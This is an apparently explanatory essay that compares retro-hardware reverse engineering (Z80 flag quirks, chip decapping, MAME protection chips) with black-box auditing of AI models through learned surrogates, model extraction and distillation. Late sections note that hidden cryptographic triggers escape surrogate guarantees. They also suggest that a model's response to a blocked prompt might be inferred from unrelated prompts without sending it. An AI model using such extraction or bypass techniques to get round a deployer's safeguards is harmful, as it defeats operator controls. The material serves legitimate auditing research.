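*z80test*, by Rak (publishing as raxoft), includes one test program that runs CCF after each instruction under test and another that runs BIT n,(HL). The added instruction exposes hidden state through visible flags. Rak warns that the BIT version probably misses many faults, because its test values were not chosen with MEMPTR in mind. An auditor can test a chatbot similarly by asking the same question after different kinds of request and checking whether the earlier request changes the answer.

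David Banks found another gap in the accepted account, this time in repeating instructions. LDIR copies a series of bytes. Young had described it as performing LDI, which copies one byte, and then stepping back two places in the program to run again if any bytes remain. If so, each repetition should leave the same flags as LDI, but Banks found that the processor changes the flags further whenever it repeats such an instruction.

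A program that lets LDIR finish will not detect those changes, since the last pass does not repeat. They can be detected if an interrupt arrives partway through and the interrupt code examines the flags. *Z80 Block Flags Test* (2021) checks for this case, and Spectrum owners have confirmed Banks's account on real machines.

### Differences between Z80s

Rak's formula describes processors made by Zilog, the Z80's designer, but many other companies made Z80s, with or without a licence. Manufacturers also moved from the older NMOS process to the lower-power CMOS process. In 1996, Simon Cooke noted that an undocumented instruction that outputs 0 on NMOS chips outputs 255 on CMOS ones. According to Scratchpad, Colin Piggot rediscovered this in 2004, when a demo Cooke had written showed an unexpected white background on a CMOS machine. Users of MSX computers found it again in 2008.

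That difference is at least consistent from one run to the next on a given chip, whereas the flags after SCF sometimes vary. *Source of origin of Z80 CMOS die* (Pycio, 2024) began a discussion in which Sergey Kiselev tested a collection of real chips. His program ran SCF with every combination of A and F and counted how often each flag was 1. Rak's formula predicts 75% of the time if Q is 0.

| Chip | Flag 5 | Flag 3 |
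|---|---|---|
| Zilog, and East German U880 | 75% | 75% |
| Toshiba CMOS | 50% | 50% |
| NEC NMOS | 75% | about 67%, varies |
| NEC CMOS | 50% | about 58%, varies |
| Soviet KR1858VM1 at 8 MHz | about 51%, varies | 50% |
| Same Soviet chip at 1.8 MHz | about 75%, varies | about 65%, varies |

The last two rows come from the same physical chip at different clock speeds. In the 2008 discussion, Andy had found that temperature and supply voltage also changed the results on an NEC chip, and that a resistor on one data line removed most of the randomness. The same processor was much less random in a ZX81 than in another Sinclair-type computer, the TS1500. Andy concluded that it might never be possible to emulate these flags fully, and Woodster decided to leave their emulation unchanged. Rak's notes now state that any model of Z80 can behave randomly on some circuit boards, although Zilog's were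 almost always stable in real machines.

CPCWiki summarises an electrical explanation from October 2024. During SCF and CCF, the processor connects two internal buses, one carrying A and the other F. If the two bits agree, the result is clear. If they differ, the voltage settles between the levels for 0 and 1, and the chip may read it as either. A chip that always reads it as 1 produces F OR A, the Zilog result. One that always reads it as 0 would produce a 1 only when both bits are 1, or 25% of the time. Toshiba's 50% fits neither pattern, but a chip would produce it if the same bus always determined the result.

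This instability makes it hard to settle disputes about individual models. In 2018, Banks reported that NEC's NMOS chips take both flags from A, and that ST's CMOS chips use Rak's formula for flag 5 but take flag 3 from A. Kiselev (skiselev) tested about 20 processors and disagreed in *SCF/CCF flags test incorrect or incomplete*. The NEC chips behaved much like Zilog's, apart from some randomness in flag 3, while the ST chips matched neither Banks's description nor Zilog's behaviour. Other testers, cited by redcode, found that ST chips behave just like Zilog's. Redcode suggests that unstable flags may have affected Banks's results, or that the results apply only to certain ST models, and still lists the ST variant as under investigation.

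Some testers may also have had the wrong chip. Pycio ordered ST processors and received two that were probably relabelled Zilog chips, one NMOS and the other CMOS.

The MEMPTR rules have a similar unresolved discrepancy. Boo-boo reported that two Soviet clones put 0 instead of A in MEMPTR's high byte when a program stores A in memory. Kiselev tested this on a KR1858VM1, one of the two models, and the flags matched A, as on a Zilog chip.

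Some emulator authors no longer treat the Z80 as a single device. Michalski's *z80emu* (2019) provides separate "flavours" for different manufacturers and processes. These handle consistent differences between models, but a flavour with fixed rules cannot reproduce a flag that changes from run to run. ruyrybeyro, whose *Z80 CPU Testing Software* identifies chips by their flags, warns that results may vary even between individual specimens.

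Randomness also limits how closely a surrogate can match an AI system. If a lending system approves the same application nine times out of ten, even a perfect description of its behaviour can predict a single decision correctly only 90% of the time. An auditor who measures fidelity against one recorded answer per application would count the other 10% as errors in the surrogate.

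## Opening the chip when outputs were not enough

Some information about a chip never reaches its outputs in a form a program can use. For example, software cannot read the top two bits of the Z80's hidden register or the settings that the Super Nintendo's picture chips copy into their latches. Emulator developers can get at this information by removing the chip's package and examining the silicon, which is called decapping. Decapping is the hardware equivalent of access to a model's weights, and it often destroys the chip.

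### Reading a stored program or a circuit

NESdev Wiki's *The reverse engineering process* describes how Visual 6502, a project that built a simulator of the 6502 processor from photographs, opens and photographs chips. The team prefers chips with a metal lid or a ceramic package, because no plastic touches the silicon. Removing a plastic package requires very hot acids and a properly equipped laboratory. The team takes overlapping photographs of the chip's surface through a microscope and joins them into one image, typically 6,000 to 10,000 pixels on each side.

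A developer who wants only the chip's stored program may need to photograph just the memory. In mask ROM, the factory builds the program into the silicon, so people can read the bits from the images, but they still have to put them in order. *If at first you don't succeed boil it in acid* (2020), by CAPS0ff, a group that extracts programs from arcade chips, describes this process for a graphics processor from Taito's *Operation Tiger*. Three volunteers typed in the bits. The program turned out to be split between the top and bottom of the memory, with alternating blocks of 1s and 0s filling the empty space. The group already had the program of a closely related chip, so one volunteer, Nathan Gilbert, could rearrange the bits until the two programs roughly matched. For another chip in the same family, someone tried to read the bits with computer vision but gave up, partly because the images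 weren't good enough.

Other chips keep their program in erasable memory, which stores bits as electric charge that ordinary photographs do not show. Taito's C-Chip, a copy-protection device in several arcade games, stores its program this way. According to Hackaday's *Dumping Arcade ROMs the Hard Way* (2018), the command that should have unlocked the C-Chip had no effect. CAPS0ff instead milled down the package, exposed the connections with acid and soldered wires to them, which took about three hours per chip.

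CAPS0ff's *Operation Wolf c-chip c-omplete!* (2018) describes failed attempts to copy the chip's program. The group first tried to cut into the wiring above the memory, which seemed too risky, and then moved the silicon into a new package, which produced only part of the program. Connecting the memory directly to outside equipment worked, but by then the group had used up all its *Operation Wolf* chips. A donated replacement contained the program of a different game, *Superman*. The group got a good copy from a second donation.

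Reconstructing the circuit itself takes much more work. The Visual 6502 team usually has to strip the chip one layer at a time, photograph each layer and line up the images. It then outlines every component and converts the outlines into a description that a computer can simulate.

### The Super Nintendo coprocessors

By 2009, the high-level approach to emulating the Super Nintendo's pre-programmed cartridge chips had nearly reached its limit. Developers had spent years studying the chips' inputs and outputs, as Filthy Pants' *Bsnes Special Chips Dumped* (2010) recounts, but only their versions of the DSP-1 and DSP-2 matched the originals bit for bit. They understood the DSP-3, ST011 and ST018 so poorly that games needing those chips were unplayable.

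Near, then known as byuu, began a project on 10 September 2009 to extract and run the original program of each of these chips. Professional firms could charge more than $100,000 per processor. Lord Nightmare, a contributor to the arcade emulator MAME, knew a hobbyist called Dr. Decapitator, who agreed to do the work for the price of the cartridges and supplies, about $250 per chip. One payment covered all three versions of the DSP-1. Supporters gave more than $2,500, including $1,000 from Łukasz Krawczyk.

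| Chips | Processor inside | How the developers got the program | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1, 1A, 1B, 2, 3 and 4 | NEC uPD77C25 | Read from the opened chips | December 2010 |
| ST010, ST011 | NEC uPD96050 | Read from the opened chips | January 2011 |
| Cx4 | Hitachi HG51B169 | Found in the game cartridge | June 2011 |
| ST018 | ARMv3 | Used the chip's own debug commands | March 2012 |

The last two programs, for the Cx4 and the ST018, were recovered without reading them from the silicon. Dr. Decapitator opened the Cx4, but its contents were very hard to read. Jonas Quinn then noticed that the program was stored unprotected in the cartridge's ordinary memory. A developer called Overload used a weakness in that program to extract the mathematical tables still inside the chip. The ST018 was also hard to read, until Near found that it would output its own program on command. blargg,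 who had earlier reconstructed the sound chip, supplied a serial link that let Near send the necessary code from a PC.

To run a chip's program, developers also needed to know the processor's instruction set. NEC's uPD77C25 had some documentation, but its faster relative in the ST010 and ST011 had none, so Near had to work out the added instructions. For the Cx4, a developer called segher reconstructed the entire instruction set by comparing the program with the existing high-level emulation. The ST018 had no usable emulation and no maker's mark, but Cydrak recognised its code as that of an ARM processor. Neural network weights are similarly hard to use without a description of the network.

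Near finished on 6 March 2012, two and a half years after starting. The extracted programs supplied the timing information that the imitations lacked. A developer can estimate how long a DSP-1 calculation takes by running the chip's program in Near's emulator and timing it, according to NESdev BBS's *HLE DSP timing*.

They also explained how the chip's versions differ. The DSP-1A contains the same program as the DSP-1 in a smaller piece of silicon, while the DSP-1B corrects some errors. Nintendo Life's *The Captivating Mystery of Pilotwings' Crashing Plane* (2019) describes one result in *Pilotwings*, which opens with a demonstration flight that replays stored button presses. The plane lands safely with a DSP-1 or DSP-1A, but the DSP-1B's more accurate calculations put it on a slightly different course and it crashes.

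A later version of bsnes still uses the imitations, according to its release notes, falling back on high-level emulation if the user does not have a chip's program. This works for every game except *SD Gundam GX* and two Japanese chess games, which never had a usable imitation.

### Errors in the earlier imitations

The arcade game *Bubble Bobble* allows an unusually direct comparison of an imitation with the original program. The game has a protection chip whose contents nobody could read. For some time, MAME ran a program from a pirated circuit board. The pirates had written it themselves after logging every time the real chip read from or wrote to memory, but MAME's developers believed it was a copy of the original. MAME Life's *Completed, at Last* (2006) notes that the pirates' program read many memory locations without using the values, because the pirates had seen the chip read them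 but did not know why.

Monsters and a clock item behaved wrongly with the pirated program. MAME's developers replaced it with their own imitation, which corrected the obvious faults. In 2006, a contributor called Trinity opened the chip, photographed it and decoded the original program by hand. The developers' imitation turned out to be very close to it, but the clock item ran out one frame too late, and there were two larger errors.

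One concerned the bubbles that players collect to spell EXTEND. The imitation chose each letter at random. The real chip has no random choice, only a counter that moves to the next of the six letters on every frame. New bubbles normally arrive 128 frames apart, and

128 = 21 × 6 + 2,

so each letter is two places after the last. A player who gets several in succession sees E, T, N or X, E, D, and then the same three again. A random choice would follow this pattern for three letters only once in 36 tries, so a modest record of letters from a real machine would have exposed the error. But a player who fires at exactly the wrong moment delays the next bubble by a frame, and a crowded screen stops new ones from appearing. These interruptions may have helped to hide the pattern. Answers from an AI system that seem random may likewise depend on when the auditor asks.

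The other error was that the imitation always compared every monster's position with the player's. The chip stops checking as soon as it finds a monster within 8 pixels of the player horizontally, so monsters later in the list may stop following the player. MAME Life reports no noticeable difference in play.

The original program also contained several functions that the game never uses. It could count coins and lives, keep track of the current round and return values from a 1,280-byte table. The pirates had logged the game's traffic with the chip, which could not reveal these functions. Sending the chip other commands might have revealed some of them. Similarly, an auditor who has only logs of a system's normal use cannot see behaviour that normal use does not trigger.

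*Operation Wolf* had more visible omissions. McPhail's *Operation Wolf* describes writing MAME's imitation of the game's C-Chip, again based on a pirated version. The main processor keeps writing the number of remaining enemies, tanks and helicopters into memory it shares with the chip. When all three reach zero, the chip signals that the level is complete. The pirates had copied this part, so the game moved from level to level correctly.

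They had missed most of what was specific to each level. The biggest gap involved one byte of the shared memory. The main program waits for the chip to change this byte from zero, then runs one of ten routines, such as the level 2 boss or a parachute drop when fewer than 45 enemies remain. McPhail found these routines by comparing the game with a prototype that Taito had probably tested with players before adding the protection. The prototype also contained cut-scenes that seem to appear at random between levels. In the finished game, a cut-scene appears if the frame count and the level number, written in binary, have no 1s in the same position. If the level number is 3, that happens on one frame in four.

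Players noticed a fault in MAME's emulation of *Contra* long before anyone knew its cause. Arkhound (2014), in *contra and clones*, reported that mines in the game's 3D stages rolled towards the lower right corner in MAME, but spread out in videos of the original machine. A MAME administrator suggested that the difficulty settings might differ, but Arkhound tried them all and got the same result. In 2019, another tester found that the fault appeared only when enemies moved from right to left, and a developer suspected a custom Konami chip that MAME did not emulate.

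The developer furrtek solved the problem in April 2021. Nicole Express' *The Best Take on Iran Contra* reports that furrtek's analysis included decapping the chip and that *Contra* uses only its division function. Developers had assumed the chip was some kind of protection, according to MAME (2021), which also warned players that the corrected game was harder. A single bug report comparing outputs had been enough to show that something was wrong, but it took another six and a half years to find the cause.

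### Scanning the picture chips

In 2020, Near proposed ways to study the Super Nintendo's picture chips, ranging from monitoring their connections to copying their circuits. The easiest was to attach a logic analyser to the pins. Near explained on near.sh that this would show the cycles on which the chips fetched background and sprite data. But someone would still have to write and run every test on the console.

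A custom board that ran the chips under a PC's control would remove that bottleneck. An emulator could log the same signals as the board, so a program could compare the two logs. Near expected this to reveal most of the chips' internal operation.

Only scans of the silicon would show the latches themselves. John McMaster had already photographed both chips at 20x magnification, but Near wanted at least 50x, and preferably 100x, to trace the logic. Developers could then describe each chip transistor by transistor in a hardware design language, and either run that description on a reconfigurable chip or use it to improve a software emulator.

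Developers have since traced both chips. For the second, *snes ppu docs* lists a simulation that the developer Quietust set up and hosts. Quietust had previously built NESdev Wiki's *Visual 2C02*, a transistor-level simulator of the older NES picture chip. The Super Nintendo repository contains little written explanation so far, though emulator authors need to know what the traced circuits do on each cycle. A separate project has built a board much like the one Near described and run the chips on it, but has not yet finished the high-speed recording.

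### What a circuit can explain

Test programs had already shown that some of the 6502's undefined instructions halt the processor. Visual 6502's simulator lets people see why. These instructions put the counter that steps through each instruction into a state it cannot leave, as NESdev Wiki's *6502 Unsupported Opcodes* points out.

A circuit can also correct a rule that seemed to fit the tests. Intel's 8085 processor has an undocumented flag, usually called K. In 1979, Wolfgang Dehnhardt and Villy Sorensen published a rule for it that uses three signs, those of the two inputs and of the result. If 1 stands for negative, K is 1 when at least two of the three signs are 1. The traced circuit instead computes

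K = V XOR S,

where S is the sign of the result and V is 1 if the result is too large or too small for a signed byte. For addition, the two rules agree on all eight combinations of signs. They differ for the 8085's own XOR instruction when both inputs are negative. The result is then positive, so the published rule gives 1, but V is always 0 for that instruction and the circuit gives 0. The circuit also makes the flag's purpose clear. After a comparison of two signed numbers, K is 1 if the first is smaller.

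### What the silicon leaves open

One 6502 instruction, opcode 8B, remains partly unpredictable even with the circuit diagram. It combines register A, register X and a byte from the program, which people call the operand. NESdev Wiki's *6502 Opcode 8B (XAA, ANE)* gives the rule as

new A = (A OR magic) AND X AND operand,

where "magic" is a constant that depends on the chip. If A starts at 0 and the other two inputs have every bit set, the result is the magic value itself. Testers have also tried all 256³, or about 16.8 million, combinations of inputs on some chips.

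| Chip | Magic value (hexadecimal) | Does the rule fully describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rockwell 6502 | FF | Yes |
| MOS 6502 from a Commodore disk drive | EE | Yes |
| MOS 8500 | FE | Yes, if it allows for pauses |
| One Synertek chip from an Atari 800XL | 00 | No, 1% to 2.7% of results are wrong |
| Chip from an Atari 65XE | 00 | No, highly unstable |

The circuit explains part of the variation. Some computers pause the processor while other hardware uses the memory connections, for example to fetch video data. The processor keeps reading those connections during the pause. This does no harm with most instructions, because the last value read replaces the earlier ones. Opcode 8B instead combines all the values with AND, so stray video data can turn 1s in the result into 0s. A tester who did not know about the pauses would see the same inputs give different answers for no apparent reason.

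The rest of the variation is analogue. The instruction connects register A to an internal bus as both source and destination, and the result depends on the strength of individual transistors, the power supply and the temperature. On the chip from the Atari 65XE, one set of inputs that should give 0 produced 46 when the chip was cold, then 66, then 6E once it had warmed up. Visual 6502 cannot reproduce this variation because its simulator treats transistors as perfect switches, as NESdev BBS's *Transistor level emulation* notes, and photographs do not provide the electrical measurements a fuller model would need.

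Transistor simulations are also too slow for playing games. The AprVisual project, which simulates the NES's processor and picture chip this way, reports that its simulation runs hundreds of times slower than the real hardware and attributes this to the method, not to inefficient code. At 300 times slower, one second of a game takes five minutes. So emulator authors still write simplified versions of the chips, but they can check these against the simulated circuit, including the registers that no test program can read.

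## What queries can prove

AI auditors rarely have anything like a traced circuit to check a surrogate against, so they need to know how much they can prove from outputs alone. Computer scientists have studied this question since the 1950s, mostly on machines far simpler than a games console. Their results are exact for small machines and show what an auditor has to assume about larger ones.

### Machines with a fixed number of states

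A Mealy machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Each input makes it produce an output and move to a next state, which may be the same one. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, define such a machine by its sets of inputs, outputs and states, plus two rules that give the next state and the output for every combination of state and input.

Suppose a device has two commands, c for "connect" and s for "send". After each command, it outputs 1 if the commands since the last reset form a valid session, meaning one c followed by any number of s, and 0 otherwise.

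| Current state | Output and next state after c | Output and next state after s |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1, connected | 0, locked |
| Connected | 0, locked | 1, connected |
| Locked | 0, locked | 0, locked |

An outsider who cannot see a system's state can still tell two states apart by finding an input sequence that produces different outputs from each. The single input c separates idle from locked. If no such sequence exists, as for values of the Z80's MEMPTR that differ only in the top two bits, a learned model can treat the states as one without making a wrong prediction.

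In 1956, Edward Moore asked how an experimenter could work out an unknown machine of this kind from its inputs and outputs. Moore gave a method whose cost grows exponentially with the number of states, and proved that no method can avoid this in the worst case. Yannakakis illustrates the problem with a combination lock. Each correct digit moves the lock one state closer to opening, but nothing visible happens until the last one. If there are d possible digits and n states, the experimenter may have to try all

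d^(n−1)

combinations. A lock with a four-digit code has five states, which gives 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. It doesn't help to know in advance that the machine is a lock with a four-digit code, because all the wrong codes produce the same response.

### Learning a machine with L*

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, avoids the exponential cost by assuming what Angluin called a "minimally adequate teacher", which answers two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner sends a sequence of inputs and records the output. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model and finds out whether it is correct. If it isn't, the learner receives a counterexample, a sequence on which the model and the system differ.

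Every run has to start from the same state, as in the Super Nintendo timing tests, so *Model Learning* (Ali, Sun and Zhao, 2019) includes a reset after each query.

*A research agenda for active automata learning* (Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2026) works through an example that matches the connect-and-send device but uses different letters for the commands. Suppose an auditor knows the two commands but nothing about the states.

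1. The auditor tries the empty sequence, c and s, and records 0, 1 and 0. (An empty session counts as invalid.) The result for c differs from the result for the empty sequence, so c must lead to a second state.
2. The auditor adds one more command after c. The sequence cs gives 1 and cc gives 0, and both values are already in the table. The auditor proposes a two-state model in which c switches between the states and s changes nothing.
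3. The equivalence query returns the counterexample sc. The model predicts 1, because s should have changed nothing, but the device outputs 0.
4. The auditor adds s and sc to the table, along with the sequences one command longer. The empty sequence and s had looked like the same state, since both gave 0. Following each with c gives 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so the auditor adds a column for the output after a further c.

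| Commands since reset | Output | Output after a further c | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | Idle |
| c | 1 | 0 | Connected |
| s | 0 | 0 | Locked |
| sc | 0 | 0 | Locked |
| cs | 1 | 0 | Connected |
| cc | 0 | 0 | Locked |
| ss | 0 | 0 | Locked |
| scs | 0 | 0 | Locked |
| scc | 0 | 0 | Locked |

The rows now show three patterns, one for each state, and a second equivalence query confirms the model. The auditor has used 14 different membership queries, counting the empty sequence, and two equivalence queries.

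For most algorithms of this type, the number of membership queries grows in proportion to the number of inputs and to the square of the number of states. This is much slower than Moore's exponential growth, but the combination lock shows that the difficult part is left to the teacher. The first membership queries all produce the same output, so the auditor proposes a model in which the lock never opens. The teacher then supplies a sequence that opens it, which nobody in a real audit can do unless they already know the code.

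### Replacing the teacher with tests

In practice, auditors replace the equivalence query with conformance testing. Any test on which the system and the model disagree is a counterexample, and if they agree on every test, the auditors accept the model. Without further assumptions, this agreement can't prove that the model is correct because, as Lee and Yannakakis point out, someone could always construct a different machine that passes the same tests.

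Researchers usually assume that the system doesn't change during the tests, accepts the same inputs as the model and has no more states than the model. If the tester can also reset the system reliably, a complete set of tests exists. The tester visits each state in the model, tries each input there, and then uses separating sequences to check which state the system has reached. With p inputs and n states, the total length of these tests grows at most in proportion to p × n³.

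For the connect-and-send device, the procedure consists of testing the eight possible sequences of three commands. Any device with at most three states that responds correctly to all eight must behave exactly like the model, however long it runs.

This guarantee no longer holds if the device may have one extra state. For example, a faulty device could drop the connection after the second s and return to idle. It needs a fourth state to record whether it has already received one s. It passes all eight tests because the fault affects only what happens after css. The sequence csss exposes the fault, since the device's last output is 0 and the model predicts 1. To rule out every faulty device with four states, the tester needs all 16 sequences of four commands.

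If the model has n states, the system has n′ and there are k inputs, the tests must in the worst case include all

k^(n′−n)

sequences of the extra length. For a system with 10 inputs, the numbers are:

| Extra states in the system | Sequences | Time at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 10 | 10 billion | About 116 days |

The combination lock follows the same formula. A model of a lock that never opens has one state and the real lock has five, so the formula again gives 10⁴, or 10,000.

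A language model has far more possible inputs. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the small model Qwen3-0.6B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Two extra states would require about 23 billion sequences. An auditor also needs a limit on the number of states. The obvious limit is one state for every text the model can take in, but that is much too large to be useful.

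### Learned models of real systems

Model learning has worked well on systems with small control logic. Aarts and colleagues learned models of payment applications on bank cards issued in the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the UK. Learning each card's model took 855 to 1,696 queries, including conformance tests, and the models had four to eight states. The applications on the Dutch cards were identical, but every other card produced a different model. The researchers found some peculiarities but no security problems.

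Chalupar and colleagues found a security flaw in a card reader for internet banking. They built a Lego robot to press the reader's keys, and the flaw appeared in a learned model with only four states. The model of a newer version of the reader had three states and did not show the flaw.

De Ruiter and Poll applied the method to TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections, and found new security flaws in three of nine implementations. The model learned from the Java implementation had two routes to exchanging application data, although the protocol allows only one. On the extra route, both sides could believe their connection was secure while anyone intercepting the traffic could read and alter the client's data. After the developers released a fix, the researchers learned a model of the new version and confirmed that the extra route was gone.

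The TLS models had only 6 to 16 states because the researchers had hand-written a mapper, a program that translates a few abstract commands, such as "send a certificate", into complete messages and simplifies the responses. This makes learning practical, but the learner cannot discover a fault that depends on a detail the mapper always fills in the same way. An auditor who reduces loan applications to "high income" and "low income" would similarly miss a rule that applies only to incomes ending in 999.

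Fortz and colleagues report that researchers have also applied these methods successfully to recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. But they list learning symbolic models of machine-learning systems as an open challenge. They also note that most methods assume a fixed system, while real software changes with updates and settings.

### Replaying faults on the original

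A fault that auditors find in a surrogate model may be just an error in the surrogate, so they should replay every such fault on the real system.

For example, suppose the connect-and-send device's specification requires it to reject every command after an error until it is reset. The auditor's first model, which has two states, breaks this rule because it predicts that s will give an error and a following c will succeed. The real device outputs 0 for both commands, so the reported fault does not exist. The false alarm is still useful because sc is the counterexample that L* needed to improve the model.

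Peled and colleagues built this idea into a method called black-box checking. A program called a model checker searches the learned model for violations of the specification before conformance testing begins. If a violation also occurs on the real system, the auditor has found a bug in the system or in its specification. If it doesn't, the learner uses it to correct the model. This often finds errors in the model more efficiently than testing arbitrary inputs, because it starts with the parts of the model that matter to the audit.

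Schuts and colleagues used a similar procedure at Philips, where a new hardware component required a rewrite of the software that starts up and shuts down an X-ray system used during medical procedures. The old and new software had to behave identically. The team learned a model of each and used a program to search for a sequence on which the two models differed. They then ran that sequence on both real programs:

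- If either program disagreed with its own model, they corrected the model and compared again.
- If both programs matched their models, the difference was real, and they changed whichever program was behaving unsatisfactorily.

The team started with a small set of inputs and gradually added more. They found problems in both the old and new software before the component went into the complete system.

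Replaying can confirm that a fault exists, but it can't reveal faults that are missing from the model. If both Philips models had left out the same rare behaviour, the comparison would have found nothing to replay. An auditor who finds no fault in a surrogate therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has tested it against the original.

### What random tests can establish

When complete testing is impossible, an auditor can settle for a statistical guarantee. Angluin proposed a version of L* that replaces the equivalence query with randomly chosen tests. The resulting model is probably approximately correct, meaning it is very likely to match the system on all but a small share of inputs.

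The calculation is simple. If a surrogate disagrees with the original on a share p of inputs, the chance that N independent random tests all agree is

(1 − p)^N.

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/N.

If an auditor runs N tests and finds no disagreement, the disagreement rate is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. A thousand tests give a limit of 0.3%, and 3 million give a limit of one in a million. This limit does not depend on the number of states or the size of the system.

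The auditor must test the surrogate on queries that were not used to build it. If the auditor finds a disagreement and corrects the surrogate, they must test the corrected version on a new set of queries.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a surrogate of a four-digit lock always predicts "closed". It is right on 9,999 of the 10,000 codes and has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. If it passes, the auditor can correctly conclude that it is wrong on less than 0.3% of random codes. But the lock's owner enters the correct code almost every time, and the surrogate is wrong whenever that happens.

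Averages can also hide errors that affect a small group. If a surrogate of a lending system matches the original on all 3,000 randomly chosen applications, the upper limit on its overall error rate is 0.1%. If 1% of applicants live in a particular district, only about 30 of those applications came from there, so the limit for that district is roughly 10%. An auditor who cares about the district should test more applications from it.

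For many systems it is unclear which distribution to use, because other people and programs choose the inputs and their choices change. Logs of past use are a starting point, but an attacker will deliberately choose inputs that are not in the logs.

Some audit questions do not require a surrogate. However complicated a lending system is, an auditor needs about 2,100 random applications from each of two groups to estimate the difference between their approval rates to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) object that direct estimates like this do not show where in the population the bias arises. They also object to reconstructing the whole model, because doing so reveals more than the auditor needs and makes the model easier to steal. Their method instead chooses queries that compare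 members of different groups, and it identifies the regions with the largest disparities. In their experiments, the fairness estimates were accurate even though several different models still fitted the answers, so an auditor can be fairly sure about one property of a system without knowing which model produces it.

### Learning a language model from queries

L* assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, but people usually run language models in a way that lets the outputs vary. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved a related result for systems with random outputs. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over all texts of a fixed length. The auditor can choose any opening and receive a randomly generated continuation, as a chatbot user does.

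The result depends on a property called rank. Imagine a table with one column for every possible opening and one row for every possible continuation. Here is a very small one:

| Continuation | After opening A | After opening B | After opening C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Y | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Z | 10% | 70% | 40% |

Column C is the average of A and B, so two columns are enough to reproduce all three, and the table has rank 2. L* treats two sequences as the same state only if their rows match exactly. Here, an opening needs no column of its own if a mixture of other columns reproduces it, so a table of low rank can describe a system with very many different states.

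Liu and Moitra proved that an algorithm can learn any model of rank S with a number of queries that is polynomial in S, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required accuracy. This number grows much more slowly than the exponential number for the combination lock, but it may still be impractically large. The algorithm very probably produces a surrogate within any chosen total variation distance of the original. A distance of 0.01 means that the probabilities the two models assign to any set of texts differ by at most one percentage point.

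The main obstacle was that errors build up as the surrogate generates text. If each token doubled the error, 20 tokens would multiply it by about a million. After each token, the algorithm replaces its estimate with the closest one that a limited mixture of the stored columns can produce. It measures closeness so that this step never moves the estimate further from the truth, and as a result the errors add up instead of multiplying.

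The auditor must be free to choose the openings. Some low-rank models contain a problem called noisy parity, where the output indicates whether a secret subset of the input bits has an odd number of 1s, but is sometimes wrong at random. Researchers believe that no efficient method can find the subset from random examples. An auditor who can choose queries can find it easily by changing one bit at a time, repeating each query to average out the errors, and seeing which bits affect the answer. Logs of a system's ordinary use may therefore be much less informative than the same number of chosen queries.

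Even so, the guarantee is weaker than many audits need. It covers text the original model would generate unprompted, not the prompts users might type. If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the model's own text, a surrogate could get every response to it wrong and the total variation distance would change by at most 0.000001. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a surrogate will reproduce the model's responses to rare triggers, including those a developer has hidden with cryptography.

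The assumption of low rank is also an idealisation. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) tested a related property on real models in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They used tables of logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, with up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations. Low-rank tables approximated these fairly well, and their accuracy hardly changed as the tables grew. The researchers could also generate a coherent response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. This suggests that an auditor might learn something about a model's response to a blocked prompt without sending it.

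The same researchers then proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) that an algorithm can learn models with approximately low logit rank if it can see the scores for every possible next token. The theorem requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the rank d increases, in proportion to 1/d^C for some large number C. On the open model OLMo2-1b, they measured a fall of only about 1/d^0.1, a rate at which halving the error requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the rank. The proof therefore does not yet cover the models that motivated it. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to a tiny model of children's stories, produced readable but odd text in which a bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

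Most commercial interfaces also reveal less than this theorem needs. They typically return scores for only the 5 or 20 most likely tokens, if they return any. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much this leaves open. Suppose a model has ten tokens and the interface shows only the top two, with relative weights of 6 and 1. Each of the eight hidden tokens can have a weight of anything from 0 to 1, so together they could account for anywhere between none of the probability and

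8 / (6 + 1 + 8) = 53%.

For a version of Qwen3-0.6B trained on mathematics problems, with the top 20 tokens visible, this upper limit averaged 91%. If the interface returns actual probabilities instead of relative scores, the auditor can calculate the hidden total by subtraction. That total averaged 17.6%, but the auditor still does not know how the model divides it among the other 151,916 tokens. These figures apply to one answer at a time, and Nie and colleagues leave open how far someone could narrow the gap by choosing each prompt based on earlier answers. An auditor who can also sample responses can estimate the hidden probabilities by repeating the prompt, but a token with a one-in-a-million chance would take a million attempts on average to appear once.

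## Training a copy of an AI model and measuring its fidelity

Learning methods that come with proofs need either a system with few states or more detailed output than most companies provide. Auditors who want a surrogate of a large AI model usually use distillation instead. They can apply it to models of almost any size, but nothing guarantees that the surrogate resembles the original, so they have to measure the resemblance afterwards.

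### From queries to a surrogate

The procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a set of queries, for example from public datasets or logs of real use.
2. The auditor sends them to the original model and records the responses.
3. A training program adjusts the surrogate until it reproduces the recorded responses as closely as it can.
4. The auditor tests the surrogate on held-out queries, which played no part in the training.

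Suppose a lending system gives one application an 80% probability of "approve" and a 20% probability of "refuse". The training program tries to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy,

L = −Σ p(i) ln q(i),

where p(i) is the original's probability for answer i and q(i) is the surrogate's. If the surrogate gives 60% and 40%, the penalty is 0.592. If it gives 80% and 20%, the penalty falls to 0.500, the lowest possible value for this application. The program averages the penalty over all the recorded queries.

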